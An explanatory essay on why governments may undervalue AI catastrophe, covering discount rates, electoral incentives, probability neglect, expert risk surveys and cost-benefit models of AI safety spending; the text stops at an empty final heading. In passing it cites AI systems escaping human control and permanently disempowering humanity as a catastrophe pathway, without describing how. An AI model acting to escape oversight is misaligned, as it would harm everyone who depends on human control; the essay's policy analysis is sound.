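# Why governments may undervalue AI catastrophe: discounting, election cycles and neglect of small probabilities

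## How a government's valuation of AI catastrophe enters its decisions

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control over the future. Extinction is the extreme case. Researchers discuss several ways a catastrophe could happen, including people using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control. Governments have held summits and commissioned reports on these dangers, but those don't show how much weight governments give the dangers when they set budgets and write laws. The state valuation of an AI catastrophe is the importance a government gives to avoiding it in its actual decisions, whatever its officials say they believe.

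There are four common explanations for why the valuation might be too low. Official appraisal discounts future losses. Leaders hold office for a few years and answer to voters who may never notice a disaster that didn't happen. People handle small probabilities badly. More immediate problems use up attention, money and staff.

On the face of it, none of this should matter much for extinction, because self-interest should give even the most powerful states enough reason to prevent it. Extinction would destroy every state. The United States or China could pay for a good deal of prevention with a small part of its budget, and its own population would be among those saved.

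In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson worked out when self-interest is enough to make one member of a group pay for a public good alone. Once one member has a public good, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the others, and avoiding extinction is about as pure an example as there could be. If the good is worth V to the whole group and one member receives a fraction F of that, the member gains by paying the entire cost C whenever F × V is greater than C. A country that would receive a twentieth of the world's benefit should therefore pay, unaided, for any measure worth more than twenty times its cost. (It will still buy less than would be best for the world, because it stops when its own gain from a little more no longer covers the extra expense.) For extinction, V is so large that the condition looks easy to meet. But a government acts on its own estimate of V, so whether it pays depends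 on how it values the benefit.

### The decision rule

A simple rule keeps track of the things that can lower that value. A government adopts a measure when

(risk removed) × (loss) × (discount factor) × (political weight) > cost

The risk removed is the amount by which officials expect the measure to reduce the probability of catastrophe. The loss is the harm a catastrophe would do to the country, measured in money. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller the further away the loss is in time. The political weight is the share of the discounted benefit that matters to the people who decide. It is 1 for leaders who fully value the public's welfare and close to 0 for leaders who expect neither credit nor blame. Finance ministries don't write down a political weight, but their decisions imply one.

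Suppose the government of a country of 100 million people sets the value of a statistical life at $10 million, meaning it will spend that much to prevent one expected death. Economists derive this figure from what people pay for small reductions in risk, so applying it to the death of a whole population is questionable, but it is good enough for an illustration. Extinction would then cost the country $1,000 trillion. Officials estimate the probability at 5% and believe that a programme of testing and inspection would cut it to 4.9%. That reduction of one in a thousand has an expected benefit of $1 trillion. A discount factor of one half lowers this to $500 billion, and a political weight of one tenth lowers it to $50 billion. The programme costs $10 billion, so the government still goes ahead, even though it has ignored 95% of the expected benefit.

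Discount rates enter through the discount factor, and the programme fails if that factor falls below one tenth. Short terms in office enter through the political weight, which depends on the electoral horizon, the period over which a leader expects voters to reward or punish a decision. The programme also fails if this weight falls below one fiftieth. The treatment of small probabilities enters through the risk removed. If an official treats one in a thousand as zero, the whole product is zero, however large the loss.

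Crowding out by more immediate problems raises the cost side of the inequality, because the $10 billion and the civil servants have other uses. If the same money would buy hospital improvements worth $60 billion, at full political weight because voters will see them before the next election, then the true cost of the AI programme is $60 billion and it fails the comparison. Crowding out can also happen earlier, when a minister dealing with a strike and a budget crisis never does the calculation.

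Because the terms multiply, moderate distortions compound quickly. If the discount factor, the political weight and the perceived reduction in risk are each halved, $50 billion becomes $6.25 billion. The government then refuses, though no single error would look scandalous. An outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell which term was small, so the evidence for each explanation needs separate treatment.

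### Two opposite errors about small probabilities

Writers use the word "neglect" for two mistakes that push spending in opposite directions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined "probability neglect" for the tendency to react to how bad an outcome is and ignore how unlikely it is. People who do this will pay nearly as much to remove a one-in-a-million risk as a one-in-a-thousand risk, and usually too much in both cases. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes this result. The opposite mistake is rounding to zero, where people treat a small probability as if it were zero and pay nothing to reduce the risk.

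Insurance offers the standard example of rounding to zero. Behavioural economists widely accept that individuals buy too little cover against rare and severe losses, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which discusses insurance for frontier AI. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on such risks, cites homeowners on flood plains who go without flood insurance. It discusses them under a heading that includes "probability neglect", a term that is used loosely. The same review describes under-preparation before a disaster and overreaction afterwards, so one population can commit both errors in turn. Worry may move people from one to the other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that some scholars of insurance think worried people have a lower threshold for paying attention to very small risks. Of the two errors, only rounding to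 zero can explain too little spending on AI catastrophe. Evidence of probability neglect in the strict sense, where fear makes people overreact to small risks, counts against that explanation unless something has kept the public from becoming afraid.

### Three other reasons for doing nothing

A government may do nothing about AI catastrophe for reasons other than undervaluing it. Its officials may doubt the estimates of the risk, hope that others will pay for prevention, or accept the danger but think that no available measure works.

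The risk a measure removes is the probability of catastrophe, times the share of it that the measure eliminates, times the chance that nobody else would have eliminated that share anyway. Doubt lowers a government's estimate of the first factor, pessimism about measures lowers the second, and hope that others will pay lowers the third. Even great powers may hope that others will pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that when a small subgroup would gain by paying for everyone, its members face a collective action problem of their own. Washington and Beijing could therefore wait for each other to act even if both meet Olson's condition.

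A government undervalues AI catastrophe, in the strict sense, when its officials accept the estimated risk, believe the proposed measure would work, expect nobody else to act, and still behave as if the danger were smaller than their own figures imply. Inaction for other reasons can look the same from outside, but each reason predicts different behaviour. Officials who merely doubt the estimates should fund better ones, since the stakes are so high if they are wrong. Those who think nothing works should fund research into something that might. Those who hope others will pay should respond to an offer to share the cost. A government that treats the risk as zero has no reason to do any of this. The record of AI policy, discussed later, allows a partial test.

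### Current estimates of the risk

Doubt about the probability of AI catastrophe is easy to defend because published estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The most quoted come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the probability, with no date attached, that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of a Harvard audience to nearly the same question, which averaged 50.5% before the event began. The contrast shows how much the estimates depend on who answers, although people who choose to attend an evening on AI risk don't represent any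 wider group.

Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 20% for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These figures aren't directly comparable, because some refer to extinction and others to a permanent loss of power.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the most usable numbers for a government because they come with dates and conditions. It reports a panel of experts' forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, so that by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030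 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. An earlier exercise by the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried experts put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%.

Official bodies have been more reluctant to give probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments initiated and more than 100 independent experts wrote, attaches no probability to loss of control in its executive summary, so an official who wants a number must rely on surveys. According to the report, current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. That assessment uses evidence published before December 2025, so it concerns systems that are now about a year old. The law blog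 Inside Privacy noted in its summary of the report that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for probabilities of doom treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew about 10%. This is good evidence that catastrophe doesn't dominate researchers' thinking, but weaker evidence that they consider it improbable, since a person can put the probability of extinction at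 5% and still worry more about misinformation. The two surveys are compatible, and the rule requires a probability, which the question about worries doesn't provide.

The spread in the risk estimates matters less than it seems to. A death toll of 10%, falling evenly, would cost the imaginary country $100 trillion. At the panel's 10% risk, the $10 billion programme is worth $200 billion before the discount factor and political weight are applied, and $10 billion after. At the 2% risk, it is worth $40 billion before and $2 billion after. Even the sceptics' 0.12%, applied to the loss of everyone, gives $24 billion before and $1.2 billion after. Over most of the published range, the two markdowns can therefore decide whether the programme seems worth funding, while doubt about the probability can't justify refusal on its own. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the programme removes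 a fiftieth of the risk, which is the least certain number in the example. The belief that nothing works is therefore a more serious rival explanation for refusal than doubt about the risk estimates.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has offered a general account of why societies neglect such risks. In a tragedy of the commons, each actor gains by drawing on a shared resource, such as a fishery, until together they ruin it. Societies can see the damage and sometimes learn to cooperate. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argued that rare catastrophes are a distinct problem because societies can't learn from them in this way, and he named three sources of neglect.

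The "unavailability heuristic" affects perceived probability. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and an unprecedented event has none. "Mass numbing" shrinks the perceived loss, a term that the four explanations don't affect. People's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths move them little more than a million. "Underdeterrence" lowers the political weight, because courts and voters discipline decision-makers by punishing them afterwards, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to do so. Much policy is uncertain, but governments can often wait, make mistakes and correct them. Wiener argued that the best case for acting in advance is the inability to learn from experience. He also warned that careless precaution against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another.

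Evidence from milder disasters supports the point about learning. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* compares 45 pairs of floods or droughts, each pair in the same area. Risk management generally reduced the damage, but a later event that was far more severe than the first nearly always did more harm, partly because it exceeded what the levees and reservoirs were designed to hold. The two exceptions were in places with better governance and heavy investment, so greater harm isn't inevitable. Lack of precedent also doesn't fully explain neglect. Pandemics have many precedents, yet *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, which discusses ignored existential risks including AI, notes that practically every country was unprepared for COVID-19.

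Wiener also predicted that experts would worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern. Survey results for AI are mixed. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 35% among the general public. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 9% of AI researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. Neither comparison is about extinction, so Wiener's prediction may hold for extinction risk even if it fails for AI in general.

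If AI first does serious but limited harm, as forecast, societies will be able to learn from it, which would make AI catastrophe less of an "uncommons" risk in his theory than an asteroid strike. Some of the panel's forecasters expected such warning events to prompt protective rules before deaths could reach a tenth of humanity. But optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt.

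## What official discount rates do to a future catastrophe

When a government department weighs a cost now against a benefit later, it reduces the value of the benefit by a set percentage, the social discount rate, for each year of delay. This rate determines the discount factor in the decision rule. At a yearly rate r, the factor for a loss t years away is 1/(1 + r)^t. Finance ministries publish their rates, so anyone can calculate how much an official rate would reduce the weight given to an AI catastrophe on a given date. That makes this explanation easier to check than the other three.

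### The Ramsey rule

Official discount rates often start from the Ramsey rule, which is based on a model Frank Ramsey published in 1928. The rule combines two reasons for treating a pound next year as worth less than a pound today.

One reason is pure time preference, δ: the government gives next year's welfare slightly less weight only because it comes later. The other is growth. If people will be richer next year, an extra pound will do them less good. How much less depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, μ, which is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when a person's consumption rises by 1%. With μ = 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much good from the pound. If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra pound falls by about μ × g a year. Together the two reasons give

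r = δ + μg

(More exactly, a pound next year is worth 1/[(1 + δ)(1 + g)^μ] of a pound now. For small percentages the bottom of that fraction is very close to 1 + δ + μg.)

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report to the British Treasury, gives the values behind the Treasury's long-standing 3.5% discount rate. The Treasury took δ as 0.5%, μ as 1 and g as 2%, which makes 2.5%, and then added 1% for "catastrophic risk".

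Growth is the largest component of the discount rate, and it applies poorly to deaths. An extra pound matters less to richer people, but they also pay more to stay alive. The version of the Green Book (the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending) that Freeman and Groom reviewed therefore discounted health at 1.5%, a rate that omits the growth term. Freeman and Groom preferred to convert health into money, raise its money value by about 2% a year, and then apply the standard rate. At the old standard rate of 3.5%, the two methods give nearly the same answer. At a standard rate of 3%, the value of a future life would shrink by only about 1% a year. An official who discounts the deaths in an AI catastrophe at the full standard rate, without raising the value of a life over time, gives those deaths far too little weight.

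The mistake would be larger if AI sped up economic growth. With μ at 1.25 and growth of 5% a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 6.75%, which would reduce the official value of avoiding an AI catastrophe. Most of that effect disappears once the appraisal accounts for how much more richer citizens would pay for safety.

### Discount factors over a century

The table gives the discount factor for a loss at three distances, if the rate stays constant throughout.

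| Yearly rate | 10 years away | 30 years away | 100 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.052 |
| 3.5% | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.032 |
| 7% | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.0012 |

At a 7% discount rate, a loss ten years away keeps about half its value and one a century away keeps about a thousandth. Moving from the highest rate to the lowest less than doubles the present value of a loss ten years away, but multiplies that of a loss a century away by nearly 200.

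The testing and inspection programme in the earlier example fails once the discount factor drops below one tenth. At a 7% discount rate, that happens if the catastrophe is more than 34 years away. The threshold is 67 years at 3.5% and about 155 years at 1.5%. If leaders valued the public's welfare fully, the programme would pass even at 7% for any catastrophe less than 68 years away.

### American rates since 2003

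In the United States, the official discount rate has changed with the party in power. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Its 2003 version told agencies to do their calculations at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximated the real return on long-term government bonds, and the 7% rate approximated the pre-tax return on private investment that a regulation might displace.

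The Biden administration's 2023 revision replaced the 3% and 7% rates with a single rate. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) explains that this rate, 2%, was based on a moving average of yields on ten-year Treasury bonds. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, with its two rates.

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% divides the discount factor for a loss a century away by about 120. For a loss ten years away, it lowers the factor from 0.82 to 0.51. A regulation with distant benefits could therefore pass in 2024 and fail in 2025 even if nobody had revised the estimate of the danger.

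### The British review of 2026

In 2003, HM Treasury adopted a welfare-based approach to setting its discount rate, which it had previously based on what the money would have earned in the private sector. It also began to lower the rate for more distant years, from 3.5% for the first 30 years to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. This raises the discount factor at 100 years to 0.051, compared with 0.032 at a constant 3.5%. Since 2018, the calculation has stopped at 125 years, so it gives no weight to anything later.

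The case for declining rates rests on uncertainty about growth. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The discount factors at 100 years are 0.37 and 0.008, which average 0.19. A constant rate of about 1.7% gives the same factor. That is well below 3%, the average of the two rates, because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average factor. Using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, Freeman and Groom found that this kind of uncertainty justifies a decline of about 0.75 percentage points over a century, less than the Treasury had assumed.

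Their new standard rate was 3%. They cut expected growth to 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25 and kept pure time preference at 0.5%. They then subtracted half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, since the prospect of a severe slump gives society a reason to save. The result was 1.875%. After comparing that with bond yields, a survey of specialists and other governments' guidance, they settled on 2% for risk-free benefits and added one percentage point because the benefits of ordinary projects are risky.

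They recommended only 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which protect society from severe, widespread losses and bring their largest benefits when everyone is doing badly. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. A department would need the Treasury's consent to use the lower rate. AI isn't among the examples, but a programme to stop an AI-assisted pandemic would have an obvious claim to that rate.

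The Treasury announced the cut to 3% in September (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026) and published its formal response to the review with the Budget on 28 October. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman is a professor, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also promised to review the rate every five years. Those totals don't show whether ministers accepted the 1.5% rate.

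The choice of rate matters much more for distant catastrophes than for near ones. Ten years out, the social insurance rate would give a discount factor of 0.86 instead of 0.74, which makes a prevention programme look 16% more valuable. A century out, with the declining rates that Freeman and Groom proposed for each type of project, the factor would be more than four times as large, at 0.34 instead of 0.08.

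### A catastrophe inside the discount rate

The 1% that the Treasury used to add to its discount rate for "catastrophic risk" makes sense for a railway. If each year brings a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves the line useless, the expected benefit in year 50 is about 60% of the planned benefit. Adding 1% to the discount rate has almost exactly the same effect. Freeman and Groom point out that the old figure combined risks to humanity's existence with individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in proportions that the Treasury never specified. If extinction had accounted for all of it, the figure would have implied roughly an even chance of extinction within 70 years, and no finance ministry acts as though the risk is that high.

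The adjustment undervalues a programme that would prevent the disaster. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year and the programme would remove it completely. Without the programme, humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving to year 50. With it, survival is certain, so the programme adds 40% of that year's welfare. An appraiser who leaves the 1% in the discount rate multiplies this gain by 0.6 and records only 24%, even though the programme would have removed the danger behind that discount.

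The remedy is to take the hazard out of the discount rate and account for it in the benefits, by comparing the chance of survival with and without the programme. Freeman and Groom (2026) went partway. They kept the 1% but reinterpreted it, as they had already done in *Discounting for Environmental Accounts* (2016), which gave advice on valuing natural resources. In their 2026 account, the 1% reflects that ordinary projects tend to bring the most benefit when people are already well off. A new commuter line, for instance, brings most of its benefits in a boom. Pandemic preparedness brings its benefits when society is in trouble and help is worth most, so for such projects they subtracted 0.5% instead of adding 1%.

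This logic applies better to an AI catastrophe with survivors than to extinction. The negative adjustment rests on the idea that a pound is worth more to people impoverished by a disaster, and extinction leaves no such people. For projects large enough to transform the economy, Freeman and Groom recommended a full analysis of the effects on welfare instead of relying on a standard rate. In a passage mainly about the environment, they also advised treating irreversible outcomes such as extinction with "real options" methods, which count the ability to change course later as a benefit.

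### Does a higher risk of extinction weaken the case for prevention?

The risk of extinction can also raise the discount rate through ordinary people's preferences. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that the more likely people think extinction is, the less they care about the future, and so the less they will invest in preventing extinction. The paper argues that this helps explain why humanity spends too little on preventing catastrophes, including those from AI.

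In their model, humanity faces a constant chance M of extinction in each period, and each person faces a separate chance m of dying. People have no other reason to discount. Someone who cares only about their own life discounts at roughly m + M, because either event would stop them enjoying what they had put aside. Someone who cares about a whole family line is in a different position, since births can replace deaths. If the family's size stays constant, m drops out and the expected welfare of the line is

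Σ (1 − M)^t × u(c_t)

where u(c_t) is the welfare from consumption in period t. The discount rate is now simply M. Growiec and Prettner also tried a version in which people care about average welfare instead of the total, and another that takes the viewpoint of a gene, which passes to only about half of the next generation. Births offset individual deaths to different degrees in these versions, but nothing offsets extinction. Raising M always makes people less patient.

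The effect is small at the levels of risk most forecasters estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated a 10% risk by 2100 if AI progresses fast, which is about 0.14% a year, and that includes catastrophes that leave most people alive. Growiec and Prettner cite typical discount rates of around 5% in economy-wide models and an average of 33% in experiments on individuals. Adding 0.14 points to either would hardly change anybody's behaviour.

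A more serious problem is that the derivation takes M as given, so nobody in it can spend money to lower M. The result therefore applies to investments whose payoff extinction would destroy, such as a pension or a forest. Prevention has a different payoff, because it makes extinction less likely.

If welfare u is the same every year, the sum above equals u/M, so a hazard of 1% a year makes the future worth 100 years of welfare and a hazard of 2% makes it worth 50. A programme that permanently cuts the hazard by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 11 years' worth of welfare if the hazard starts at 1%, but only 2.6 if it starts at 2%. Part of the paradox therefore remains even when spending can reduce M. A small, fixed reduction is worth less in a more dangerous world because something else will probably destroy what it saves.

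That comparison leaves out all other discounting and assumes that the size of the cut stays the same as the hazard grows. If people also discount at 2% a year for other reasons, the future is worth about u/(0.02 + M). A measure that halves the hazard then adds about 1.2 years of welfare when the hazard is 0.1% a year and about 2.2 years when it is 0.2%. Doubling the hazard nearly doubles the value of the measure, which is the opposite of the paradox. The value keeps rising until the hazard reaches nearly 3% a year, about twenty times the rate implied by the panel's 10%.

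The paradox also depends on the danger lasting forever. Some people expect most of the risk from AI to fall in the years when systems first overtake human abilities, after which humanity will either have lost control or be fairly safe. If so, removing one percentage point of risk saves 1% of the future beyond those years, whether the risk began at 2% or at 20%. Growiec and Prettner's mechanism is therefore a weak explanation for a government's refusal to pay for prevention. Like Wiener, they also point to the lack of precedent, which explains the refusal better because people who dismiss extinction as speculative leave the hazard out of the calculation.

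### Whether later generations should count for less

Ramsey himself thought pure time preference "ethically indefensible". On this view, a person's suffering matters equally whenever they live, and the only good reasons for discounting are economic growth and the chance that future people won't exist. Nicholas Stern took nearly the same position in his 2006 climate change review for the British government. He set δ at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for possible extinction.

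William Nordhaus, the American economist who built one of the first models of the costs of climate change, objected that Stern's figure didn't match how people behave, because they demand much higher returns before they give up consumption now. He argued that if a government accepts low returns on climate policy when other investments pay more, it leaves future generations poorer than they could have been. He used 1.5% for pure time preference, plus a growth term, so that his model would fit market returns.

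Nordhaus's argument is persuasive for most public projects, because a generation that loses one benefit can receive another in its place. It is much weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to inherit the alternative investments, however well they performed.

If welfare is discounted at 1.5% a year, the welfare of someone living 500 years from now counts for less than a thousandth as much as that of someone alive today, while at 0.1% it counts for about 60%. Freeman and Groom kept the Treasury's δ of 0.5%, but acknowledged that some approaches to welfare require zero and that there is little good evidence of what the public wants. They advised departments to stop calculating a second version with δ at zero and to show undiscounted costs and benefits year by year instead, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately.

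These distant people are relevant even if extinction happens soon, because they would never be born. If each future year would have been equally good, the share of the total loss that falls more than a century from now equals the discount factor for 100 years. That share is about 0.1% at a discount rate of 7%, 5% at 3%, and 90% at 0.1%. At the rates governments use, an appraisal therefore counts mainly the people alive today and their children, even when the catastrophe is extinction.

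### A catastrophe within a few decades

The timing of the risk determines how much discounting reduces the weight given to deaths among people alive when a catastrophe strikes. If the risk in the panel's forecasts for fast AI progress is spread evenly within each period (up to 2030, then to 2050, then to 2100), its average discount factor is about 0.67 at a constant 1.5%, 0.49 at 3% and 0.28 at 7%. The highest official rate therefore leaves more than a quarter of the loss, and most of what it removes is risk after 2050.

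If the testing programme removes the same share of the risk in every period, discounting at 7% cuts its value from $200 billion to about $57 billion, still far more than it costs. If AI progress is slow, the programme is worth $40 billion before discounting and about $10 billion at 7%, which is roughly break-even. At 3% it would be worth about $19 billion, well above break-even.

Discounting can therefore change a decision that is already close, particularly in the United States, where agencies must show results at 7%. It can't explain why a government would ignore a danger that its own advisers expect within ten years, since even 7% only halves the value of avoiding it. A low rate also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. HM Treasury requires departments to follow the Green Book when they propose significant public spending, but the manual doesn't set the government's objectives, so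 if no minister asks for a programme against AI catastrophe, officials will have no proposal to apply the rate to.

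## Economic models of what reducing AI risk is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) made the most direct attempt to estimate how much it would be worth paying to prevent an AI catastrophe, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He used the value of a statistical life, as American agencies do when they regulate road safety and pollution, and his main calculations gave no weight to future generations. He found that under most of the assumptions he tried, the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion.

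### How Jones's model works

One typical person stands for the whole population and faces a single decision. Over a period of T years (ten in the baseline), this person divides their income between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk of extinction, x. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and survivors face no further risk from it. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

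u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × β × L

Here u(c) is the welfare from consumption, p(x) is the chance of extinction, L is the welfare of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts L for the wait. More spending lowers p but leaves less to consume. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in better odds of survival. Jones turned that condition into a formula for s, the share of income that should go to safety:

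s / (1 − s) = e × p × v

The effectiveness of spending, e, is the percentage by which extinction risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life, v, is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones thought 0.01 was a plausible minimum for e and took the extinction risk, p, as 1%. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, his back-of-the-envelope estimate of the share of GDP to spend on safety.

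The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve. If society spends G years' worth of GDP on safety in total, the remaining risk is

p = p₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

where p₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones set p₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half, so a full year's GDP would bring the risk down from 1% to 0.75%. That isn't an optimistic view of safety research. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The answer is much higher than 1.8% mainly because the curve implies an effectiveness of 0.275 at that level of spending, far above the minimum of 0.01.

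| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates four fifths of it | 12.5 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
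| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Very effective safety measures lower the best share, from 15.8% to 12.5%, because the job needs less money.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including extinction risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65%, and between the two in only about 2%.

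### When the best spending is zero

Jones also gave an approximate formula that shows what drives these results:

s ≈ (φ × p₀ × v) − 1/(ξ × T)

The product in the first bracket is the willingness to pay, which is the value, in years of GDP, of the lives that the removable risk threatens. Here v is about 120, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, and Jones discounts the ten-year wait at 1% a year. The willingness to pay is therefore half of 1% of 120, or 0.6. Subtracting 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, leaves 0.4, which would mean spending 40% of GDP.

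The approximation greatly overstates the exact solution of 15.8%. It ignores the fact that giving up consumption hurts more as people have less left, and it understates how quickly the returns to safety spending diminish. It is still useful for finding where spending stops being worthwhile. The best amount is zero when

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

At the baseline the left side is 3. It falls to 0.6 if either φ or ξ is a fifth of its baseline value, and to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1%. Spending nothing is therefore right when the risk is very low or when little can be done about it. On Jones's other assumptions, the sceptical forecasters who put existential catastrophe at 0.12% by 2100 would be right to spend nothing.

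Yet the imaginary testing programme described earlier was worth funding even at 0.12%, because it reduced risk far more per dollar. With American GDP at about $31 trillion, Jones's baseline implies that the first $10 billion removes about one nine-thousandth of the risk, whereas the testing programme was assumed to remove a fiftieth for the same price. Jones's curve does not allow for a few cheap measures that work unusually well, so a zero in his model is evidence against a huge general effort but is little evidence about a particular inexpensive one.

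Raising the discount rate in Jones's formula from 1% to 7%, the highest official American rate, lowers the discount factor for the ten-year wait from about 0.90 to 0.51 and willingness to pay from about 0.6 to about 0.34 of a year's GDP. Even then, the approximation still gives a budget of 14% of GDP, and the exact equation gives about 9.6%.

The discount rate matters more when the risk is lower. At a risk of 0.5%, raising the rate from 1% to 7% cuts the best share to spend from 8.3% to about 1.9%. At 7%, the best share is zero if the risk is below about 0.4%, compared with 0.24% at Jones's own rate. An official using a 7% rate could therefore conclude that nothing should be spent, but only if they also thought the risk was fairly low.

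### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones used the pandemic to argue that societies do pay sums like these. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people and governments cut back economic activity to limit its spread. He reasoned that if avoiding a 0.3% mortality risk was worth 4% of GDP, avoiding a 1% risk from AI could be worth at least as much.

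This is weak evidence about what a government would choose to spend in advance. No legislature voted for a prevention budget of 4% of GDP. Much of the loss came from individuals who stayed at home while the disease was killing people around them, and staying at home protected them in particular. Jones saw little sign that 4% was the right amount. The pandemic does show that a rich country can bear a cost of that size to avoid deaths, which counts against the idea that his numbers are unaffordable.

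### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending than governments undertake, even if it gives no weight to future generations, and they listed specific measures. They were responding to longtermists, who hold that preventing extinction matters above all because of the vast number of people who might live later. They objected that a government acting on this view would demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would remove it from office.

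The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the next hundred years carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

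Their measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Vaccine research, protective equipment and other biodefence would take about $176 billion, and a national network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens about $122 billion. Measures against nuclear war would cost up to $10 billion, and AI safety research and governance up to another $10 billion. They assumed that the measures together would lower the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. If each life is valued at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

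Shulman and Thornley then put every cost at the start of the decade and every benefit at the end, and discounted at 7%. The benefits were still $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would be those of Americans already alive, so counting only those people reduces the benefits to $517 billion. With the department's central value of a life, a 3% discount rate and their best guess of a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

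Most of that money would go to biology, so the total alone is a poor guide to the value of AI spending. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade. By the same arithmetic, the $10 billion of AI measures would pay for themselves if they removed about 1/700 of that risk.

Shulman and Thornley could also make the case for the pandemic measures without forecasting unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. AI has no such record, so the case for the $10 billion depends entirely on judgement.

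### Weak evidence on risk and on what money buys

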